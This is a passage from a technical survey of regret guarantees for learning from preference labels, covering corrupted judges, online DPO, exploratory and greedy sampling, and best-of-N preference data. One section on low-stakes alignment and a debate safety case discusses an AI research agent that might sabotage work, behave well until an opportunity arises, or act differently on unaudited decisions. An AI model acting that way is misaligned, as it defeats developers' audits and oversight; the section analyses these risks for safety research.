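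The algorithm also needs an upper limit on $C$ in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true number exceeds that limit. Setting the limit at $\sqrt T$ doesn't worsen the rate, but Di and colleagues cite a 2022 result that prevents much improvement. An algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean data can't also guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$ once this adversary can make more than order $\sqrt T$ flips.

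Using several judges can reduce noise but not a bias they share. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) let $M$ sources label every comparison between the learner's behaviour and a reference policy. Each source's win probabilities may deviate from the ideal ones by at most $\omega$ in total over $T$ rounds, and the sources' labels must be independent of one another given the pair. If the environment's dynamics are known, decision regret is of order $\sqrt{T/M}+\omega$, omitting dimension and logarithmic factors.

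No algorithm can avoid the dependence on $\omega$. In Shi and colleagues' example, one of two responses beats the reference with probability $\tfrac12+\omega/T$ and the other with probability $\tfrac12$, but all sources return fair coin flips. The sources' deviations stay within the budget, and no algorithm can tell which response is better, however many sources it uses. Simply pooling the labels can be much worse, with regret of order $\omega\sqrt T$, because the confidence region doesn't account for the bias. Shi and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by giving uncertain comparisons less weight, as Di and colleagues' does.

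With 10,000 rounds and four sources, the two terms are equal at $\omega=50$, an average deviation of half a percentage point per round. When $\omega$ is larger, extra sources help little. A judge who always gives long answers a five-point advantage would bring $\omega$ to 500 if the answers differed in length in every comparison.

If corruption is unlimited, it's unclear which response the learner should have chosen. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) allows a different, arbitrary table of win probabilities in each round, fixed before the learner starts. It compares the learner with the item that has the highest total Borda score over all rounds, where an item's Borda score in a round is its chance of beating another item picked at random. The algorithm draws both items from a weighted distribution, estimates each item's score by dividing observed wins by the probability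 of drawing that pair, and shifts weight towards items with high estimated scores. With $K$ items and $T$ rounds, its expected decision regret is at most $6(K\log K)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For nine items, this bound falls to 0.1 per round only after about 4.3 million comparisons.

Saha and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Two good items may differ only in how often they beat bad ones, so the learner has to keep showing items it has already identified as bad. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) proves a lower bound of order $d^{2/3}T^{2/3}$ even when preferences never change, so the adversary isn't the main reason for the slow $T^{2/3}$ rate.

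### The low-stakes argument

Bounds on total error matter for safety if the harm from a system adds up gradually. Paul Christiano (2021) sets out this idea in *Low-stakes alignment*, where a setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions can do serious damage. Developers can then keep labelling the system's behaviour and retraining it, and they need good performance only on average. New kinds of input will cause errors at first, but retraining corrects them before the harm becomes large.

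*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* by Buhl and colleagues (2025) uses a similar idea in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. The safety case is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work. Developers train the agent through debate, in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers and a human judges the result. The argument has four main claims: the agent is good at debate, good debate performance implies that it is mostly honest, continued training during deployment keeps it honest, and the deployment can tolerate some errors. Regret bounds are relevant to the last two claims.

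The usefulness of the bound for honest labels depends on the stakes. With a million candidate reward functions, it allows an average of 693 large errors over any number of decisions. If each error costs $10, the total is about $7,000, which is negligible over a billion decisions. But the bound doesn't restrict when the errors happen, so one of them could be a decision that destroys the company's data. This would happen with a system that behaves well until it finds an opportunity to do such damage. Average performance in training can't establish that the stakes are low, so access limits and other safeguards have to make them low.

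The guarantee also depends on how soon each label is used. The mixture updates after every label, whereas developers retrain in batches. If each label takes effect only 1,000 decisions later, a standard method runs 1,000 separate learners in rotation, and the regret bound grows by the same factor. For a million candidates, the bound becomes 13,900 nats, or 1.39 nats per decision over 10,000 decisions. That is twice the loss from always guessing 50%, so the bound is useless until the system has made far more decisions.

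Labeling every decision of a deployed system may be impractical, but random audits partly solve this problem. If developers check each decision with probability 1%, independently of its content, the expected sum of squared errors over all decisions is at most 100 times the bound for audited ones. The 693 large errors become 69,300, which may still be acceptable if each does little harm. The system must not be able to tell which decisions developers will audit, or it could behave differently on the others.

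No theorem extends the mixture's regret bound to large neural networks trained by gradient descent. Developers can still measure regret by recording each prediction before its label arrives and comparing the total loss with a benchmark's. This measures past performance, but the low-stakes argument also requires the system to keep performing well as inputs change. And if judges consistently approve of a subtle kind of sabotage, both the system and the benchmark will learn to predict that approval, so the measured regret will stay low.

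## Guarantees when the model being trained supplies the responses

In online preference training, developers keep collecting comparisons while they train the language model, and the model writes the responses that judges compare. The labels therefore concern the model's current behaviour, which earlier labels have shaped. But judges give no feedback on kinds of responses that the model never writes.

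### The training loop

Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy $\pi_t$ writes a response to a new prompt. The second response comes from the same policy or from another model.
2. A judge compares the two responses.
3. The developer refits the reward function to all comparisons so far.
4. The developer computes the next policy from the new reward estimate $\hat r$.

The last step uses KL regularisation, which penalises distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before preference training. The next policy maximises

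$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi}[\hat r(x,a)]-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where a large $\eta$ means a weak penalty. The solution is

$$\pi_{\hat r}(a\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{\eta\hat r(x,a)}}{\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'\mid x)\,e^{\eta\hat r(x,a')}} .$$

If the reference policy gives a response 1% of the time and that response's estimated reward is 1 higher than every other response's, then with $\eta=5$ the next policy gives it 60% of the time.

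Taking logarithms shows that $\hat r(x,a)$ equals $\tfrac1\eta\log\frac{\pi_{\hat r}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Rafailov and colleagues use this identity to write the Bradley-Terry loss in terms of the policy, which merges steps 3 and 4. Online direct preference optimisation (online DPO) repeats this merged step with fresh responses.

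The pairs in this loop are neither independent nor identically distributed, because earlier labels determine the policy. But the choice of pair is still predictable, so the martingale bound for adaptively chosen pairs applies. The bound fails if the model being trained is also the judge, because the judge's preferences then change between rounds.

Developers usually collect many pairs from one policy before refitting the reward model. The pairs in a new batch can be independent draws conditional on the earlier batches, but the next policy moves away from the distribution that produced them. If $\eta=20$ and refitting changes no reward by more than 0.1, a response can become up to 55 times as likely as before.

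So getting the right responses in front of judges is harder than estimating rewards for responses they have already seen. The learner faces a trade-off between exploration, which gathers information, and exploitation, which uses what it already knows. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) treats this trade-off as central to online learning. All the guarantees below concern decision regret, and most measure it by the regularised objective $J$ with the true reward.

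### When sampling from the policy fails

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives the better one with probability $e^{-\eta/2}$, which is about 1 in 22,000 at $\eta=20$. The best regularised policy almost always gives the better response. Its reward is about 1 and its penalty is about 0.5, so its value is about 0.5, while the reference policy's value is almost zero.

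Online DPO starts from the reference policy and draws both responses from it, so nearly every pair consists of two copies of the worse response. Labels on such pairs carry no information about the reward difference. A judge first sees the better and worse responses together after 11,000 rounds on average, or 243 million at $\eta=40$.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version. For every $\eta$ above 11.5, there is a two-response problem in which, with constant probability, all policies from the first $\tfrac12e^{\eta/8}$ rounds fall at least 1/8 short of the best regularised value. At $\eta=100$, that is about 134,000 rounds. The result also holds for versions of DPO that collect comparisons in large batches or use a fixed dataset. Drawing fresh responses from the current policy doesn't help if that policy is extremely unlikely to produce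 the good response.

### Exploratory preference optimisation

Xie and colleagues' algorithm, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), draws one response $a_t$ from the current policy and the other, $b_t$, from the reference policy. It then minimises the DPO loss with one added term:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\pi}\Big\{\alpha\sum_{i\le t}\log\pi(b_i\mid x_i)-\sum_{i\le t}\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac1\eta\log\tfrac{\pi(w_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w_i\mid x_i)}-\tfrac1\eta\log\tfrac{\pi(l_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l_i\mid x_i)}\Big)\Big\}.$$

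Here $w_i$ and $l_i$ are again the winner and loser, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of exploration. The added term favours policies that give low probability to the reference policy's responses. In the two-response example, the second sum is constant while every pair consists of two identical responses, so the added term alone determines the next policy. That policy avoids the common response as far as the policy class allows, and the judge soon compares the rare response with the common one. If the rare response is bad, the labels move the policy back toward the common one.

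This is a form of optimism, the principle of acting on the most favourable view that the data still allow. For the best policy under a reward function $r$,

$$\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}=r(x,a)-V(x),$$

where $V(x)$ is the highest regularised value attainable on the prompt. Low probabilities for the reference responses therefore imply a high $V$. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, the added term selects one whose implied rewards promise a lot. Either the promise is correct and the policy does well, or labels on its responses refute it.

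The proof starts from an exact identity. Let $\hat r_\pi=\tfrac1\eta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ be the reward function implied by a policy, and let $\pi^\star$ be the best regularised policy. Then

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi)=\tfrac1\eta\,\mathbb E_{b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(b)-\log\pi^\star(b)\big]+\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi,\;b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat r_\pi(a)-\hat r_\pi(b)-r(a)+r(b)\big].$$

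The added term controls the first expectation. The second is the error in the implied reward difference between a response from the new policy and one from the reference policy. The labels limit this error only on pairs from earlier policies, so the proof has to bound how often a new policy can move to responses that earlier policies rarely gave. $\pi^\star$ would make both parts zero, so a policy that minimises the combined objective can do worse only by the statistical error.

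How often policies can reach new territory depends on coverability,

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\inf_\mu\ \sup_{\pi,x,a}\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}$$

for a single prompt. It measures how well one distribution $\mu$ can cover every policy in the class at once, and it equals the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy gives to that response. A class of 1,000 policies that each always give a different response has a coverability of 1,000. In the two-response example it is at most 2, although the best policy gives the better response 22,000 times as often as the reference policy does at $\eta=20$.

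If total rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the class $\Pi$ contains $\pi^\star$, and no implied reward exceeds $V_{\max}$ in absolute value, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the best policy found in $T$ rounds falls short by at most the order of

$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\log^2T}{T}} .$$

The developer has to identify that best policy with validation data. With a million policies, $C_{\text{cov}}=2$, both limits equal to 1 and a target of 0.1, this requires about 600,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms of $T$. The figure doesn't depend on $\eta$, so it also holds at $\eta=40$, where passive sampling takes an average of 243 million rounds to compare the two responses once.

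The theorem assumes that the objective is minimized exactly, but the added term makes the objective non-convex, even for simple policies, and therefore harder to minimize. Xie and colleagues expect this difficulty to increase as the penalty weakens.

They also tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three rounds of training, a large batch of pairs per round and a preference model as judge. The control used the same procedure with $\alpha=0$.

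| Benchmark | Before preference training | Control, round 3 | XPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, length-controlled) | 9.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.5 | 72.9 | 76.0 |

Xie and colleagues warn that win rates on the chat benchmarks can differ by three to four points between training runs with different random seeds. The gains of 2.0 and 2.3 points are smaller than that, so the experiment shows that the method runs at this scale but is weak evidence that the added term helps.

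### Value-incentivised preference optimisation

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, add optimism to the reward fit instead. In each round, their algorithm (VPO) draws two responses from the current policy, collects a label and solves

$$r_{t+1}=\arg\min_r\Big\{\ell(r)-\alpha\max_\pi J(r,\pi)\Big\},$$

where $\ell$ is the summed Bradley-Terry loss and $J(r,\pi)$ is the regularised value of $\pi$ if $r$ is the true reward. The next policy is the best one for $r_{t+1}$. The bonus rewards estimates under which some policy would do very well.

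By itself, this objective has no minimum, because adding a constant to every reward raises the bonus without changing the loss. VPO therefore requires the average reward under a fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ to be zero. With that constraint, the bonus simplifies to

$$\max_\pi J(r,\pi)=-\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi_r(a\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\big],$$

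and the algorithm again becomes DPO with one extra term. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, that term is essentially the one in XPO.

The VPO theorem covers linear rewards with $d$ features and parameter vectors of length at most $C$. Cumulative regularised regret is at most of order

$$e^{2C+\eta C}\sqrt{\kappa dT},$$

up to logarithms, where $\kappa$ is the largest ratio between the calibration and reference probabilities. Collecting $M$ labels per round divides the bound by $\sqrt M$. Feature dimension replaces coverability as the measure of complexity, but the exponential factor now contains $\eta$. With $C=1$ and $\eta=20$, it is 3.6 billion. The bound therefore loses its value with weak penalties, which is where passive sampling fails.

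In a simulation with ten responses, VPO with a suitable $\alpha$ had slightly more regret than plain maximum likelihood over the first 100 rounds and less in the long run. Cen and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs and used $\eta=1$, a strong penalty at which random sampling already finds most good responses.

Both algorithms combine exploration with reward fitting. Many pipelines instead fit a reward model first and explore afterwards, which can fail badly in environments with several steps. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows this for learners that see only one reward for a whole sequence of actions. A learner that fits the reward first and then explores optimistically under that fit can get stuck where it collects no useful data, however long it continues. The paper's joint method needs a number of samples proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\epsilon^2$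 for $H$ steps and a target error $\epsilon$, apart from logarithms and the complexity of the function classes.

### Greedy sampling

Other theorems show that no bonus is necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* analyses a loop without one, which samples one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, computes a maximum likelihood estimate, and adopts the best regularised policy for that estimate. "Greedy" means that the algorithm treats its estimate as correct, although the policy still chooses responses at random.

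For rewards between 0 and 1, cumulative regularised regret is at most of order

$$e^{\eta}\,d_E\log(NT/\delta)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. This requires independent prompts and a class of $N$ reward functions that contains the true one. The eluder dimension $d_E$ measures how often a new pair can be surprising. For each new pair, one looks for two reward functions in the class that nearly agree on all earlier pairs but disagree on this one, and $d_E$ adds up the squared disagreements, relative to those on earlier pairs, along the worst possible sequence.

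The improvement from $\sqrt T$ to $\log T$ comes from the penalty. Without it, the policy picks the response with the highest estimate, so an error of size $e$ can reduce the value by up to order $e$. The penalty makes the policy change smoothly with the estimate, so an error near the optimum reduces the regularised value by only order $\eta e^2$. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, and $\eta=5$. Overestimating one of them by 0.1 lowers the regularised value by 0.0061, and overestimating it by 0.05 lowers it by 0.0016. If squared errors fall like $1/t$, the losses add up like $\sum1/t$, which is 9.8 over 10,000 rounds. Losses proportional to the error itself would add up like $\sum1/\sqrt t$, which is 198 over the same number of rounds.

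The other ingredient is a limit on how far any candidate policy can be from the reference policy. If rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, both the numerator $e^{\eta r}$ and its average under the reference policy lie between $e^{-\eta B}$ and $e^{\eta B}$, so

$$e^{-2\eta B}\le\frac{\pi_r(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\le e^{2\eta B}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, the upper limit is $e^\eta$. The average squared error under any candidate policy is then at most $e^\eta$ times that under the reference policy, which supplies one response in every round. The method can use the current estimate without seeking out uncertain responses, because the reference policy eventually provides every response that matters.

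A logarithmic bound can still contain large factors. For linear rewards, $d_E$ also grows with $\log T$. In the earlier example with 50 features and 450,000 comparisons, the limit on the corresponding sum was 910. With that limit, a million reward functions and 99% confidence, the bound is about 0.17 per round at $\eta=1$, ignoring constants. At $\eta=5$ it is 9.4 per round, which is more than any candidate policy can lose.

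The paper's simulations use six responses, five-dimensional features and $\eta=1$. Greedy sampling and the optimistic versions converged at similar speeds, but greedy sampling had slightly higher regret. At $\eta=1$ the density ratio is at most 2.7, so these simulations don't test the conditions under which greedy sampling should perform poorly.

### Regret that stops growing

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) obtains a stronger rate for an easier goal, low temperature-zero regret. This regret is the reward lost by always choosing the response that the fitted reward function ranks highest. It falls to zero once the top choice is correct, even if the estimated rewards are still inaccurate. Under Kang's conditions, the expected total regret stays below a fixed constant however long training continues.

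The proof assumes that, for every reward function in the class and almost every prompt, the best response beats all others by at least some $\Delta>0$. It also assumes that the class is compact, which here means that finitely many of its members approximate all the others to any chosen accuracy. Under these assumptions, a reward function that picks wrong responses often enough to have positive regret has a loss at least $\gamma$ higher than the true function's on pairs from the reference policy. The density ratio preserves part of this difference on pairs from any later policy. The probability that maximum likelihood still prefers a wrong function therefore falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite.

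That sum can be very large. If $\eta B=5$, a policy can give a response 22,000 times less often than the reference policy does. Kang's algorithm draws both responses from the current policy, so in the worst case an informative pair is 485 million times rarer than if both came from the reference policy.

The margin condition is more restrictive than it appears. Two reward functions that differ by less than $\Delta/2$ everywhere must agree on the best response. If training can move continuously between any two reward functions in the class, it can do so in steps smaller than $\Delta/2$, so the best response never changes. All functions in such a class therefore agree on the best response, which leaves nothing to learn about it. Linear models and neural networks with freely adjustable weights form classes of this kind. The theorem can be useful only if the class consists of separate groups of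 reward functions with none in between. It therefore suits a choice among a few distinct hypotheses better than it suits ordinary reward-model training.

### Beyond the Bradley-Terry model and the KL penalty

In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) ask whether fast rates depend on the exact form of the KL solution. They assume that response $a$ beats response $b$ with probability $\mu\big(\phi(a)^\top\Theta\,\phi(b)\big)$, where $\mu$ is a known link function such as the sigmoid and $\Theta$ is an unknown matrix with $\Theta^\top=-\Theta$. This model allows cycles. For example, with three feature vectors at 120-degree angles and a suitable $\Theta$, each response beats the next 70% of the time. They define regret as how far the policy's regularised win rate against its strongest opponent falls below one half.

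Their proof replaces the KL formula with strong convexity, a lower limit on how sharply the penalty curves. Let $X$ be the regret of one round and $e$ the estimation error. To leading order, $X$ is at most a multiple of $e$ times the distance between the policy and its strongest opponent. Strong convexity limits that distance to a multiple of $\sqrt{\eta X}$. So $X$ is at most a multiple of $e\sqrt{\eta X}$, and dividing by $\sqrt X$ and squaring gives a bound on $X$ of order $\eta e^2$. Regret is therefore at most quadratic in the estimation error for other strongly convex penalties, as it is for KL.

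The resulting regret bound for greedy sampling is of order $\eta d^4(\log T)^2/C_{\min}$, apart from further logarithms. This rate has no factor of $e^\eta$, but the theorem assumes that the available responses cover all feature directions, and $C_{\min}$ measures how well they do so. With $d = 50$ features, $T = 450{,}000$ rounds and $\eta = C_{\min} = 1$, the bound is about a billion, far more than the total possible regret. The theorem's alternative rate, $d^2\sqrt{T/C_{\min}}$, gives 1.7 million, which is also too large to be informative.

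### Whether the two sides conflict

The density ratio explains how passive sampling can fail and greedy sampling can succeed, even though online DPO is itself greedy. The following figures are for the two-response example with rewards between 0 and 1.

| $\eta$ | Largest density ratio $e^\eta$ | Reference probability of the better response | Average rounds until a judge sees both |
|---|---|---|---|
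| 5 | 148 | 8.2% | 7 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.67% | 75 |
| 20 | 485 million | 0.0045% | 11,000 |
| 40 | $2.4\times10^{17}$ | 0.0000002% | 243 million |

The wait is shorter than $e^\eta$ in every row, so the example is consistent with the greedy bound. The greedy bound is logarithmic in $T$ because $\eta$ is held fixed, while $\eta$ grows in the lower bound of Xie and colleagues.

The factor $e^\eta$ is nearly unavoidable for greedy sampling, as the example shows when the reference probability of the better response is changed to $e^{1-\eta}$. Staying at the reference policy then adds about $1.3/\eta$ regret per round, and the average wait is about $e^{\eta-1}/2$ rounds. If the fitted rewards stay equal until a label shows otherwise, the total regret is about $0.24\,e^\eta/\eta$, or 5.9 million at $\eta=20$. A better proof could therefore reduce the exponential factor by at most about a factor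 of $\eta$.

Which bound is smaller depends on the penalty and the number of rounds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and all factors other than $T$ and the exponentials are set to 1, the average greedy regret bound of $e^\eta/T$ falls below XPO's $e^2/\sqrt T$ after $e^{2\eta-4}$ rounds. That is about 400 rounds at $\eta=5$, 8.9 million at $\eta=10$, and far more than any realistic dataset contains at $\eta=20$.

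The penalty also changes what counts as success. Suppose a language model would write a correct new proof with probability $10^{-12}$, and the proof's reward is 1 higher than that of any other answer. At $\eta=10$, the best regularised policy writes the proof about twice in 100 million attempts, so a greedy learner can have almost no regularised regret without ever finding it. The guarantee is reassuring for a developer who wants a modest improvement on the reference policy, but it offers very little to one who hopes that feedback will uncover abilities the model almost never shows. Xie and colleagues designed their algorithm for the latter case.

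### The exponential cost of a wide reward range

XPO avoids a factor of $e^\eta$, but its bound still contains $e^{2R_{\max}}$. Unlike the first factor, this one comes from the flat ends of the sigmoid, as the curvature constant does for fixed lists, and it would remain even if every response were easy to find. If one response beats another 99% of the time, $R_{\max}$ is at least 4.6 and $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is at least 9,801. The number of rounds grows with the square of this factor, so it increases by a factor of at least 96 million.

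Xie and colleagues call exponential dependence on the reward range an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) disputes this and presents SE-POPO, which it describes as the first algorithm whose guarantee avoids the exponential factor. It also argues that the factor reflects a real limitation of earlier algorithms, not merely a loose analysis.

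How those algorithms form pairs helps to explain this. Suppose the reference policy usually gives responses with reward 0, and the learner has found two responses with rewards 9 and 10. They win 99.988% and 99.995% of comparisons against a reference response. Estimating the difference between their rewards with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 240,000 such comparisons, but only about 20 if the two are compared directly, because the better one then wins 73% of the time.

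A learner can therefore use far fewer comparisons by comparing new responses with good ones as soon as it has some. Large reward differences are still as hard to measure, but the learner doesn't need their exact size just to find a policy that avoids the much worse response. A guarantee on the policy can thus avoid the exponential factor, even though estimating rewards accurately over the whole range still takes many comparisons.

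### Choosing the second response

The same reasoning affects which model should supply the second response. VPO and Kang's version of the greedy algorithm draw both responses from the current policy, while XPO and the original greedy algorithm draw the second from the reference policy. Xie and colleagues note that drawing both from the current policy can result in too little exploration when the penalty is weak, even if the reference policy covers the good responses well.

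The problem arises when the policy becomes confident too early. Suppose it gives one response with probability 99.99%, and the only alternative is better and has probability 10% under the reference policy. Two draws from the current policy differ once in 5,000 rounds. If one draw comes from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, the judge sees both responses in one round out of ten, so comparisons that can reveal the mistake occur 500 times as often.

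Later in training, the advantage can reverse. If the current policy gives several good responses and the reference policy mostly gives bad ones, pairs from the current policy are far more informative, as in the example with rewards 9 and 10. A developer who doesn't know which case applies can alternate between the two methods. For a given pair of policies, half the comparisons then come from the better method, so reaching the same precision takes at most about twice as many comparisons as that method would need alone.

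XPO's theorem also holds if the second response comes from any other fixed policy or from a randomly chosen earlier policy. Using earlier policies keeps old behaviour in the comparisons while the typical quality of the second response rises during training.

Another common method generates more responses than the judge compares. One baseline in the XPO experiments was a publicly released model whose developers had generated eight responses per prompt, four times as many as XPO, and paired the best with the worst. This baseline scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 29.4 for XPO and 27.3 for the two-response control, but 23.1 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.2 for XPO and 24.9 for the control. Given the variation between training runs, these results don't show which sampler is best. Pairing the best with the worst uses scores to choose the pair, so the guarantees above apply only if a fresh,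 independent label then decides the winner.

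## What best-of-N selection does to the learned reward

Best-of-$N$ selection can be used to build preference data from generated responses. A judge, often an existing reward model, picks the best of $N$ responses as the chosen one, and the rejected one is either the worst of the set or drawn at random from the other $N-1$. This is separate from using best-of-$N$ to choose outputs at deployment. If the resulting pair is not given a fresh label, the procedure violates predictable choice, and the fitted rewards need not match the rewards behind the judge's choices.

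### When winners and losers are separate draws

Pukdee and colleagues start from the finished dataset instead of assumptions about a judge. Suppose that, for a given prompt, every winner comes from a distribution $p_+$ and every loser comes independently from a distribution $p_-$. Among comparisons of $a$ and $b$, the odds that $a$ is the winner are

$$\frac{p_+(a)\,p_-(b)}{p_+(b)\,p_-(a)}=e^{r(a)-r(b)},\qquad r(a)=\log\frac{p_+(a)}{p_-(a)} .$$

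The data therefore follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the reward is the log ratio of the two probabilities, even if no judge was involved. If a "good" generator writes some response 20 times as often as a "bad" one does, that response's reward is higher by $\log 20$, or about 3.0, than that of a response both write equally often. The difference in frequency may come from a verbal habit that no reader cares about.

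Conversely, if a dataset's win probabilities have Bradley-Terry form, some pair of distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$ reproduces them. The dataset's own winners and losers may still be dependent, as they generally are when an honest judge compares two independent responses. Pukdee and colleagues suggest testing for independence as a diagnostic, and say that data in which someone edits a bad response into a good one is likely to violate it. This test can therefore flag a dataset whose win probabilities do have Bradley-Terry form. Their other criterion, that the odds for every compared pair equal $h(a)/h(b)$ for some positive function $h$, is exact. It implies that for any three responses, the odds of $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$ multiply to 1.

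### Targets with an independent rejected response

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* applies this theorem to a simplified recipe, in which the winner is the best of $N$ draws and the loser is one further draw from the base distribution. The judge makes no mistakes and no two responses tie. Let $F(a)$ be the probability that a base draw is no better than $a$, and $F^-(a)$ the probability that it is strictly worse. The best of $N$ draws is $a$ if all draws are no better than $a$ and at least one of them is $a$, so

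$$P_{\text{best}}(a)=F(a)^N-F^-(a)^N,\qquad r(a)=\log\frac{P_{\text{best}}(a)}{P_{\text{base}}(a)} .$$

The ratio inside the logarithm equals $\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}F(a)^{N-1-j}F^-(a)^j$. Every term grows as $a$ moves up the ranking, so the learned reward orders all responses correctly.

With four equally likely responses, the formula gives the following values.

| Response | Probability of being the best of 2 | Learned reward, $N=2$ | Probability of being the best of 4 | Learned reward, $N=4$ |
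|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 7/16 | 0.56 | 175/256 | 1.01 |
| Second | 5/16 | 0.22 | 65/256 | 0.02 |
| Third | 3/16 | −0.29 | 15/256 | −1.45 |
| Worst | 1/16 | −1.39 | 1/256 | −4.16 |

The learned gap between the top two responses rises from 0.34 to 0.99. The calculation uses only the order of the true rewards, so the learned gap would be the same whether the top response were slightly better than the second or far better. A developer who treats the learned rewards as amounts of quality would mostly be measuring the base distribution and $N$.

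The gaps stay finite because the recipe produces some reversed comparisons, in which the extra draw is better than the best of the $N$ but is recorded as the loser. In the example, these make up 29% of the usable comparisons at $N=2$ and 13% at $N=4$.

If the loser is instead the worst of $N$ separate draws, the learned reward is the log ratio of the best-of-$N$ and worst-of-$N$ probabilities. It also preserves the order, with larger gaps. At $N=4$, the top two rewards are 3.70 apart.

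### Rejecting a response from the same set

Developers normally take both responses from the same candidate set, in which case the closed form fails. With an error-free judge, the chosen response is better than the rejected one in every comparison, so the observed win rate for each pair is 100%. Widening the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses in any pair lowers the loss, so maximum likelihood has no solution unless the rewards are bounded.

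When rewards are limited to a range, the best fit depends on that range. With the same four responses and $N=2$, all six pairs are equally common. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the best fit is 1, 0.60, −0.60 and −1, so the middle gap is three times as large as the others. If they may range from −5 to 5, the best fit for the same data is 5, 1.68, −1.68 and −5, with nearly equal gaps. In practice, a single pass over the data or a penalty on large weights also limits the rewards, but less transparently.

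The paper proves that, as $N$ grows, the reward fitted to each practical recipe approaches the reward fitted to its independent counterpart. For a random rejected response, the mean squared difference between the two sets of reward gaps is at most $c_B/(N-1)$, where $B$ bounds the size of the rewards, so the bound on the root-mean-square difference shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N-1}$. The proof compares the two data distributions. Without ties, an extra draw beats the best of $N$ others with probability $1/(N+1)$, and these reversed comparisons account for part of the difference between the recipes. As they become rare, the two expected losses become similar for every reward function in the class. The curvature of the loss then implies that the two minimisers are also close.

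For a worst-of-$N$ rejected response, the bound is $c_B\,\rho^N$, which shrinks exponentially in $N$, but very slowly when $\rho$ is close to 1. In the proof, $\rho$ is the probability that a single draw misses the best response or the probability that it misses the worst, whichever is larger. With four equally likely responses, $\rho$ is 0.75. If a language model writes its best response once in a million attempts, $\rho$ is at least 0.999999 and $\rho^{16}$ is still almost 1.

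The constant in the bound is also a problem. Both theorems cover reward functions of bounded size, and the range of the closed-form target widens as $N$ grows. In the four-response example with $N=4$ and a random rejected response, the rewards must be allowed to differ by 5.16 to include the target. The proof's constants then give a bound of at least 4,900 on a squared difference that can't exceed 107. So the theorems establish the direction of the change but don't guarantee that the closed form is accurate at a realistic $N$.

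### Judges who make mistakes

An existing reward model always gives the same response the same score, so it makes no errors relative to its own scores, whereas people can judge inconsistently. Suppose a person picks the best of $N$ responses according to the Plackett-Luce model and the developer rejects one of the others at random. For any set that contains $a$ and $b$, the probability of choosing $a$ and rejecting $b$ is $e^{r(a)}$ times some factor, and the probability of the reverse is $e^{r(b)}$ times the same factor. The odds of the first outcome against the second are therefore $e^{r(a)-r(b)}$, so maximum likelihood recovers the person's reward differences at any $N$. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) uses a concentration bound for such win rates. After 1,000 rounds won by either $a$ or $b$, the chance that $a$'s share of the wins is more than five percentage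 points too high is at most 0.7%.

Using the worst response as the rejected one distorts the learned rewards even with this judge. If the person ranks three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the developer keeps only the first and last, the learned gap between the best and worst responses is 3 instead of 2. The gap between the best and middle responses becomes 1.81, and the gap between the middle and worst becomes 1.19. This happens because a pair enters the data only if the judge ranks one of its responses first and the other last, so the selection of pairs depends on the judge's answer.

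### Larger margins, fewer kinds of comparison

Two things determine whether a reward model orders a pair correctly: the target gap, or margin, and the estimation error. In the recipe with an independent rejected response, the margin between $a$ and $b$ is

$$N\log\frac{F(a)}{F(b)}+\text{a term that stays bounded as }N\text{ grows}.$$

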